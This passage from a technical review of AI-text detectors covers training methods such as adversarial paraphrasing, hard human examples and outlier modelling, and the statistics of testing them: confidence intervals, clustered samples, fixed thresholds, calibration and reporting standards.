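The results for small edits were mixed. Deleting, inserting, swapping or replacing words in the OPT test lowered the detector's accuracy by 17 points on average and BERT's by 15, but it lowered the detector's F1 by 14 points and BERT's by 17. The detector still scored higher than BERT on both measures after the edits. Three programs that search for edits to fool a detector also succeeded less often against it than against BERT. TextFooler, for example, succeeded 54.5% of the time against the detector and 61.5% of the time against BERT.

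### Training against a paraphraser

RADAR, which Hu, Chen and Ho introduced in 2023, trains two models against each other. A paraphraser rewrites AI text and is rewarded when the detector classifies the result as human. The detector then trains on human text, the original AI text and the new paraphrases, and the cycle repeats. Each round produces paraphrases that are hard for the current detector to classify, whereas a fixed set might soon become easy.

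RADAR did become robust to paraphrasing, which hardly changed its AUROC in tests by Zha and colleagues and by Shill and Nandi. But it wasn't a strong detector to begin with. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.83 for it on three public collections. Training a detector against one kind of rewording evidently doesn't prepare it for every new source.

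### Hard human examples

Pangram's hard-negative mining aims to reduce false positives by also training the detector on human texts it wrongly flagged. If a detector's false-positive rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 human texts contains about one that it wrongly flags, while searching a million texts yields about 1,000.

A developer who adds wrongly flagged human texts to the training data also needs AI texts on the same subjects. Otherwise, adding many legal documents could teach the detector to label all legal writing as human. One solution is mirror prompting, in which a language model reads a human text, writes a prompt that could have produced it, and then answers that prompt. Thorat and Caines (2025) generated some of the student essays in *DACTYL* with a similar method, which they credit to Pangram.

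Searching for hard examples also finds labelling mistakes. Suppose 1% of a million supposedly human texts are really AI-written. A detector that catches 95% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.1% of human text will flag 9,500 AI texts and 990 human ones. About nine in ten of the "hard human examples" would be mislabelled AI text, and training on them would teach the detector to miss such text. Using text written before 2020 largely avoids this.

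Thorat and Caines credit Pangram's strong results to its retraining on difficult texts. Pangram had the highest average AUROC of nine existing detectors on their test, at 0.96. However, Pangram doesn't disclose all its data or its model's size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of retraining.

### Machine text that imitates people

The AI texts in the DACTYL dataset come from 11 language models that saw human examples before writing, five for tweets and one each for reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and stories. The training set has about 84,000 AI texts and 374,000 human ones. A detector trained on MAGE, which covers 27 generators, had an average AUROC of only 0.79 on DACTYL's test set.

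Thorat and Caines trained their own detectors on DACTYL in two ways. One used the standard loss, which judges each text separately. The other compared AI texts with human texts and gave extra weight to the worst mistakes. For one AI text $i$ and $n$ human texts, the core of this second loss is

$$\lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{L_{ij}/\lambda}\right)$$

where $L_{ij}$ is large if human text $j$ scores close to or above the AI text, and $\lambda$ controls how much the worst cases dominate. Suppose $L_{ij}$ is 0 for nine human texts and 2 for a tenth. The plain average is 0.2, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ the formula gives about 0.92. Training therefore concentrates on the hardest human texts without a separate search for them.

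The two kinds of detector did about equally well on DACTYL's own student essays, with the standard kind slightly ahead. On essays from other datasets, the results were very different:

| Training loss | AI essays caught | Human essays wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.7% | 91.4% |
| Extra weight on the worst mistakes | 84.2% | 0.7% |

The standard detector flagged human essays more often than AI ones, despite training on 11 generators and human-like text. The second loss may not explain the whole difference, because most detectors with it were also trained for an extra round on balanced batches. The table gives the lowest false-positive rate each kind achieved on this test, so the 0.7% for detectors with the second loss may be optimistic. Choosing the lowest rates can't explain why the standard kind's rate was as high as 91.4%.

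Both kinds of detector trained on DACTYL, so this comparison doesn't measure the benefit of training on human-like AI text. Measuring that would require another detector trained on text that the same 11 models wrote without examples.

### Treating human writing as outliers

An ordinary detector learns a boundary between human and AI text. Zeng and colleagues argue that human writing is too varied for any training set to represent, so their detector models AI text and treats whatever lies far from it as human. In one version, an encoder $\phi$ converts each text into a list of numbers, and $c$ is the centre of the AI training texts. Training pulls the $N$ AI texts towards that centre by minimising

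$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \phi(x_i)-c \rVert^2$$

A new text counts as human if its distance from $c$ exceeds a threshold.

To support the idea, they measured the average cosine distance between texts, which runs from 0 to 2:

| Collection | Between AI texts | Between human texts | Between AI and human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| RAID, with altered texts | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

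On RAID, human texts were further from one another than from AI texts, as we would expect if human texts were scattered around a compact AI cluster. But the cluster may be partly a product of the encoder's earlier contrastive training, which pulls some texts together and pushes others apart. The distance of 1.60 between human and AI texts means that their embeddings point in nearly opposite directions, which would be surprising unless the encoder had learned to separate them.

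This version had an AUROC of 0.983 on familiar sources, 0.979 on unseen kinds of text and 0.934 on unseen models. An earlier detector, DeTeCtive, scored 0.765 on unseen kinds of text and 0.843 on unseen models. With unseen models, the false-positive rate worsened more than the AUROC did. At a threshold that caught 95% of AI texts, it rose from 9% on familiar sources to 26%.

The detector does use human writing in training, through a second loss term that pushes human and machine texts apart. Zeng and colleagues prove that a two-class detector can fit its training data well and still fail on more diverse human writing, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such a detector. Some of their comparison figures are also unreliable. Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.617 on MAGE in their main table but 0.881 in the text.

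### A plain classifier does well and still fails

Zeng and colleagues compared their outlier method with their own two-class detector, which scored only 0.890 on MAGE. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, got 0.982 on MAGE by fine-tuning the larger version of RoBERTa in the usual way. The two papers may have used different parts of MAGE, but much of the outlier method's advantage on familiar text probably came from comparing it with a weak detector.

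Shen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each kind. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 59% of AI texts on average, compared with 80% on the standard test. Average AUROC was still 0.934. But the detector wrongly gave high-confidence AI scores of at least 0.95 to 3,019 (60%) of 5,000 human texts from unseen domains.

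They also tried pooling several benchmarks. Each row of this table gives AUROCs on one benchmark, and the last two columns are for detectors that hadn't trained on it:

| Test benchmark | Trained on this benchmark | Trained on one other benchmark (average of three detectors) | Trained on the three others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.997 |
| MAGE (mixed) | 0.982 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
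| FAID (academic text) | 0.997 | 0.808 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE (mixed) | 0.976 | 0.789 | 0.868 |

Pooling the training data raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.83, but the pooled detector always used the larger RoBERTa and some of the others didn't. With the smaller RoBERTa, the pooled detector averaged 0.79. Scores on MAGE stayed close to chance with either model.

The choice of texts sometimes mattered more than their number. A detector trained on just 500 human texts and texts polished by GPT-3.5, all from MIRAGE, scored 0.995 on the peer reviews and 0.920 on FAID, while the detector trained on MAGE's far larger collection scored 0.931 and 0.718. Polished text may be good training material because it differs from human writing mainly in style. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, both detectors caught only about 4% of FAID's AI texts.

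### Does better transfer have a price?

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that detectors transfer to new generators mainly by recognising typical, predictable prose. Models such as ELECTRA already represent how typical a text is before fine-tuning, which amplifies this signal. But polished human writing is also typical, so the same signal leads detectors to mistake it for AI text.

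To test this, Smirnov trained a simple classifier on ELECTRA's original representations. Its AUROC on unseen generators was 0.752, compared with 0.831 for a fully fine-tuned detector. Since guessing gives 0.5, the simple classifier achieved 76% of the full detector's improvement over chance. When he matched human and AI texts on typicality, as the model represents it, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

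In the hardest test, the detector had to wrongly flag 69% of formal human writing from other collections to catch 90% of text from unseen generators. When the human and AI texts came from the same domain, it wrongly flagged 13% of the human texts.

Smirnov tried several ways to remove the bias. Directly erasing the typicality signal preserved detection of text from new generators, but the false alarm rate on formal essays rose by 11 percentage points. Training the detector adversarially to ignore the signal lowered a measure of cross-generator detection from 0.76 to 0.16, and false alarms on news still rose.

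These failures are good evidence against the remedies he tried, but they don't prove that every detector must trade fairness to formal writers against detection of new generators. His proofs mainly cover detectors that judge human text by typicality alone, and he acknowledges that the general claim isn't a theorem. He also reports a correlation of −0.85 between the two measures across 56 deployed detectors. But his analysis excludes 20 detectors that did badly on both, which by itself would make the correlation more negative.

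The only solution Smirnov found was to train on labelled formal human writing, which a search for hard human examples can also supply. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero did well on both professional human writing and plainly prompted AI text. But they may have been trained on text from the same generators, so this result doesn't refute his claim about unseen generators.

### How a remedy spoils the test

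Once the debating-site team trains on essays by Generators B and C, testing on B and C becomes internal validation. The same applies to a paraphraser whose rewordings the team uses in training. The detector may have improved, but the team needs to test it on a Generator D or another paraphraser to find out whether it improved on text from unfamiliar sources.

In Shen and colleagues' work on FAID, a classifier sorted English-exam essays into human, AI and mixed text with 73% accuracy. After further training on labelled essays from the same source, it reached 92%. That helps anyone checking more of those essays, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would do on another exam. Smirnov's best result with few labels has the same limit. A classifier given about 25 labelled texts per class reached an AUROC of 0.893 on new generators, but the labels appear to have come from the target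 texts.

Overlap between training and test data can be hard to notice when detectors train on many public datasets. Fakespot, one of the detectors that Thorat and Caines tested, had trained on the Amazon review collection from which DACTYL takes its human reviews. In their pooling experiment, Shen and colleagues removed any training text that shared a run of 30 tokens with a test text.

A test set can stop being independent if it is used to choose a detector, even if the detector never trains on it. Shen and colleagues combined their original detector with one adapted to each new kind of text using 10 labelled examples per class. They tried several ways of weighting the two and kept the one that worked best on MAGE's ten held-out domains. The combined detector caught 69% of AI texts there at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 59% for the original, but this figure partly reflects that selection.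 On HC3, a separate collection, the gain was smaller, from 90% to 92%.

Suppose the debating-site team trains 20 versions of its detector, each of which would be right on 80% of student essays in the long run, and tests them all on the same 200 essays. Scores on a test that size vary by about 3 percentage points by chance, so if the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will score about 85%. The team keeps that version and reports a 5-point improvement, but the version will score about 80% on new essays. Real versions share many errors, so the best score would usually be inflated by less.

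Next, the team reads the essays that the chosen version got wrong and uses Generator A to write similar ones for training. The student essays have now shaped the training data without appearing in it, and after a few more rounds the detector may fit those 200 essays much better than student writing in general. The team can keep using them to guide development, but the final test needs essays from another school that it hasn't used for any decision. If the team changes the detector after seeing that result, it needs essays from a new source to test it again.

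## How many texts are needed, and which numbers should be reported?

The debating-site team's 200 student essays give only rough estimates of its detector's error rates. The detector wrongly flagged 30 of 150 sound essays, or 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 14% to 27%. (If the team repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.) The false-negative rate was also 20%, but its interval is wider, from 11% to 33%, because only 50 of the essays were fallacious.

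### Rare errors and small groups

The textbook interval for an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ texts is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a detector makes no errors, $p$ is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the true rate were certain to be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that this formula is unreliable on small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 test items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which was used for the student essays above.

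When there are no errors, a simple calculation gives an upper limit. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent texts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 495 human passages that Pangram and GPTZero classified without error in Epoch AI's test, the limit is about 0.6%.

Small groups leave much more uncertainty. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, or 48%, with an interval from 32% to 65%. This was also the highest miss rate among nine combinations of genre and generator, so it probably overstates the true rate a little. If Pangram's true miss rate had been 10% in all nine, the highest observed rate would still have averaged about 18% by chance. But 48% is far above that, so Gemini's scientific writing seems unusually hard for Pangram to detect.

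To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $m$, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent texts. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 human texts. Shen and colleagues sometimes also report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Checking that rate to within 0.05 points would take about 15,000.

Estimating AUROC takes fewer texts because it uses every score. *powerROC* (2025), a tool for planning such tests, recommends a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. The debating-site detector's AUROC of 0.88 has an interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.94 by a standard approximation, so the team would need about 330 essays with the same mix to meet that recommendation.

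### Several texts from one source

These calculations assume independent texts, but Epoch AI's human passages come in groups of five by the same author. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction for such groups, the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(k-1)$$

Here $k$ is the number of texts per author and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on texts by the same author. With five texts per author and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 495 passages carry about as much information as 225 independent ones. The upper limit on the false-positive rate then rises from 0.6% to 1.3%. If the detector always treated an author's five passages alike, the effective sample size would be 99, the number of authors, and the limit would be 3%. The 0.3 is an assumption, because the correlation can't be estimated from a test with no errors.

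The correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without it on real tests of language models. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups alongside the number of items.

Paraphrase tests have the same problem. Suppose the team tests 400 essays and three rewordings of each, for a total of 1,600 verdicts. If errors on versions of the same essay have a correlation of 0.8, those verdicts provide about as much information as 470 independent ones.

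The team can allow for this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The team draws 400 essays at random, with replacement, from the 400 originals, so some appear more than once and others not at all. All of an essay's rewordings are included each time it is drawn. The team recalculates the error rates, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the range spanning the middle 95% of the results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way. If some students wrote several essays, the team should resample students instead.

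A bootstrap doesn't help when there are no errors, since every resample will also have none. It also needs enough groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for related methods. A test at three schools therefore can't show how much error rates vary between schools, however many essays each school supplies.

Pairing each example with its own rewording can make a comparison more precise. In the entailment test by Verma and colleagues, rewording lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 1.2 points on 1,126 examples. Treating the original and reworded examples as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 3.1 points. Pairing them, as Miller recommends, reduces the margin to about 1.7 points, so the drop could still be due to chance.

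### When AUROC holds and the error rates move

In an invented example, a detector's scores for sound and fallacious essays each follow a bell curve with the same spread. The two averages are three standard deviations apart, and the team sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of sound essays. Then a new source of essays shifts every score by one standard deviation:

| Change in all scores | AUROC | Sound essays flagged | Fallacious essays caught |
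|---|---|---|---|
| Down by one standard deviation | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% |
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Up by one standard deviation | 0.98 | 9% | 95% |

With the old threshold, the detector makes nine times as many false accusations in one case and misses most fallacies in the other.

Text length can change the false-positive rate even if the average score stays the same. Many AI-text detectors average a statistic over all the tokens in a text, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, calculate what happens to a threshold set on human texts of $n_0$ tokens when the detector meets texts of $n$ tokens:

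$$\text{new false-positive rate} = 1 - \Phi\left(z\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z$ is 2.33 for an original rate of 1%. The rate rises to 5% at half the length and to 12% at a quarter.

They then set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200-token texts and applied them to 10-token texts. Binoculars flagged 29% of the human texts. A detector based on log-likelihood flagged only 1%, because its average score for human text fell as the texts got shorter.

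Janga and Zhan say that the results match their theory, but the mix of texts changed along with their length. News made up a third of the human texts at shorter lengths and only 2.5% at 200 tokens. The kind of text affects the false positive rate. At 50 tokens, a log-likelihood threshold meant to flag 5% of all human texts flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news.

A validation study should therefore fix the threshold before the test and keep it unchanged. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) sets each detector's threshold on one collection so that the detector flags at most 5% of 2,000 human texts, then applies the same threshold to other collections. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) also keeps one threshold throughout, but chooses it to maximise the average accuracy on human and AI text, which doesn't limit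 false accusations.

A threshold set on a small sample is uncertain. In Janga and Zhan's simulations targeting a 1% false-positive rate, thresholds set on 100 human texts had actual rates mostly between 0.02% and 3.7%. With 1,000 texts, the range was 0.5% to 1.8%. It also helps to check the threshold on new texts from the same source, as Shill and Nandi did. Their thresholds flagged 1.1% of the unaltered human texts in one collection and 0.9% in the other, so the much higher rates on some altered texts weren't due to a badly set threshold.

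### Measures that focus on low false-positive rates

AUROC also gives most of its weight to false-positive rates that no school would accept, so the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful. In the example above, the detector catches 75% of fallacious essays at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 91% at 5%.

Partial AUROC averages the detection rate over a range of false-positive rates, such as 0% to 5%. For the same detector it is about 81%, while guessing would give 2.5%. It is useful for comparing detectors when the tester hasn't chosen an exact false-positive limit. But like AUROC, it depends only on ranking, so it would be the same in all three rows of the table. A detection rate would also be the same across the rows if the tester picked a new threshold for each source.

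Calibration matters if people read the scores as probabilities, because they will expect about 80% of essays with a score of 0.8 to be fallacious. A detector that is well calibrated on a balanced synthetic set can be badly calibrated in use if the share of fallacious essays is different. On the balanced set, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that an essay is fallacious. If only one essay in 20 is fallacious, the odds become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%, even if the essays within each class haven't changed.

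Measuring calibration takes more data than most tests of text evaluators have. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) reports 100 simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated medical model, each with 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the studies' estimates of the true risk ranged from about 60% to 100%.

A common rule of thumb in medicine is to have at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to plot calibration. Riley and colleagues consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the model's predictions are distributed. *External validation of clinical prediction models* notes that even 200 of each can be too few. The debating-site team has only 50 fallacious student essays.

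### How many flagged texts are true positives?

If a share $\pi$ of texts are positive, a detector's precision is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{detection rate}}{\pi \times \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts are positive and a detector catches 95% of them, or 475 of 500. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 negatives, so its precision is 83%. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it flags 475 negatives, and its precision falls to 50%.

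Uncertainty about the false-positive rate makes precision uncertain too. With no false positives in 495 passages and an upper limit of 1.3% on the false-positive rate, precision in this example could be from 79% to 100%. A report should give precision for several plausible shares of positives, using both the estimated false-positive rate and its upper limit.

### A single score for accuracy and stability

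*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) proposes a single score for AI-text detectors that combines accuracy at low false-positive rates with stability across sources. The accuracy part is a weighted AUROC, $W$, which averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, with the weight halving for every 5-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate. Random guessing would score about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUROC.

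For stability, they find the threshold in each source that gives the largest gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. They then calculate $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the false-positive rates at those thresholds. The combined score is

$$\text{average } W \times 2^{-10\sigma}$$

so a standard deviation of 10 percentage points halves it. Multiplying the two parts means that high accuracy can't make up for very poor stability.

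Ranking detectors by the combined score instead of AUROC can reverse their order. On seven kinds of writing paraphrased by Mistral-7B, Binoculars had a slightly higher AUROC than Fast-DetectGPT (0.906 versus 0.892) but a lower combined score (0.274 versus 0.386), mainly because it was less stable.

Ayoobi and colleagues rightly argue that a detector in use needs a threshold set in advance, but their stability measure doesn't test how well such a threshold works, because it uses a new threshold for each source. If every score in one source shifted by the same amount, the threshold would shift too and the measure would not change. A detector with a false-positive rate of 30% in every source would also count as perfectly stable. A better measure would apply one fixed threshold to every source and report how much the false-positive rate varies.

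A combined score also doesn't show which part caused a low result. Such a score may help rank detectors, but a school needs the separate error rates.

### A plan for the debating-site detector

The team decides that the detector may flag at most 5% of sound student essays. It collects 1,000 sound essays from one group of schools, sets the lowest threshold that meets this limit, and writes it down. The final test uses essays from other schools, and generators and paraphrasers that played no part in development:

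| Source | Separate groups, or cells | Essays per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Forum posts, class essays, competition speeches | About 200 fallacious, 600 sound |
| New generators | Generator D, Generator E (two new model families) | 200 fallacious, 200 sound |
| Reworded student essays | Human paraphrase, back-translation, a new language model | 200 fallacious, 200 sound |

Each student contributes one essay. A quarter of the essays are fallacious, so the team needs about 800 per genre to get 200 fallacious ones. If the detector flags 30 of 600 sound essays in a genre, the interval for its false-positive rate is 3.5% to 7%. If it misses 40 of 200 fallacious essays, the interval for its miss rate is 15% to 26%.

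Generators D and E answer the same questions as the students. The three rewording cells start from the same 400 student essays, so the team can compare each rewording with its original. Testing every combination of genre, generator and kind of rewording would require far more essays or leave very few in each cell.

Two teachers label every essay, including the generated and reworded ones, without knowing its source or the detector's result. A third teacher decides when they disagree. The final test therefore requires at least 8,800 readings. A team that can't manage that many should test fewer kinds of text and say which ones it left out, instead of testing every kind with 30 essays each.

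The report gives the false-positive and false-negative rates for every cell, with intervals and the number of source essays. For rewordings, it also gives the flip rate and the share of essays with at least one flip in three rewordings. It includes AUROC alongside these figures to show whether a new threshold might help. If the team tests many differences between cells for significance, it should correct for the number of comparisons, as *evalci* does.

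The results should show the worst cell on its own line. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 4% of the human passages in Epoch AI's test, but 16 of its 19 errors were on fiction, where its false-positive rate was 10%, compared with about 1% on blogs and scientific writing. The average would badly mislead a magazine that publishes short stories. Since the worst cell may be worst partly by chance, the team should test it again on new essays before drawing firm conclusions about the size of the problem.

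In some cells, it may be best to give no verdict. Janga and Zhan propose this when even the upper limit of a detector's detection rate is below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 80%, none of their three detectors would give verdicts on texts of 200 tokens or fewer. The best of them, Binoculars, caught only 59% of AI texts at 200 tokens.

### Reporting standards from medicine

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item standard for reporting tests of medical prediction models, developed through surveys of researchers, clinicians and others, then a consensus meeting. Several items apply directly to text evaluators. Researchers should justify the sample size, explain how the test data differ from the development data, and report any steps to keep labellers from knowing the model's predictions. They should give confidence intervals, including for important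 subgroups, and say whether they adjusted the model after seeing the results. They should also say where to find the study's protocol, or that there wasn't one.

A study can follow the checklist completely and still be badly designed, because the checklist covers only what to report. The report of a text evaluator test also needs details that a medical study doesn't, such as the version of each generator, the exact prompts, how the team reworded texts, and how many reworded texts kept their original label.

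Anyone who tests a text evaluator should also report which texts were used to set the threshold and whether it changed between text sources. TRIPOD+AI includes the source of the threshold only as an item for studies that develop a model.
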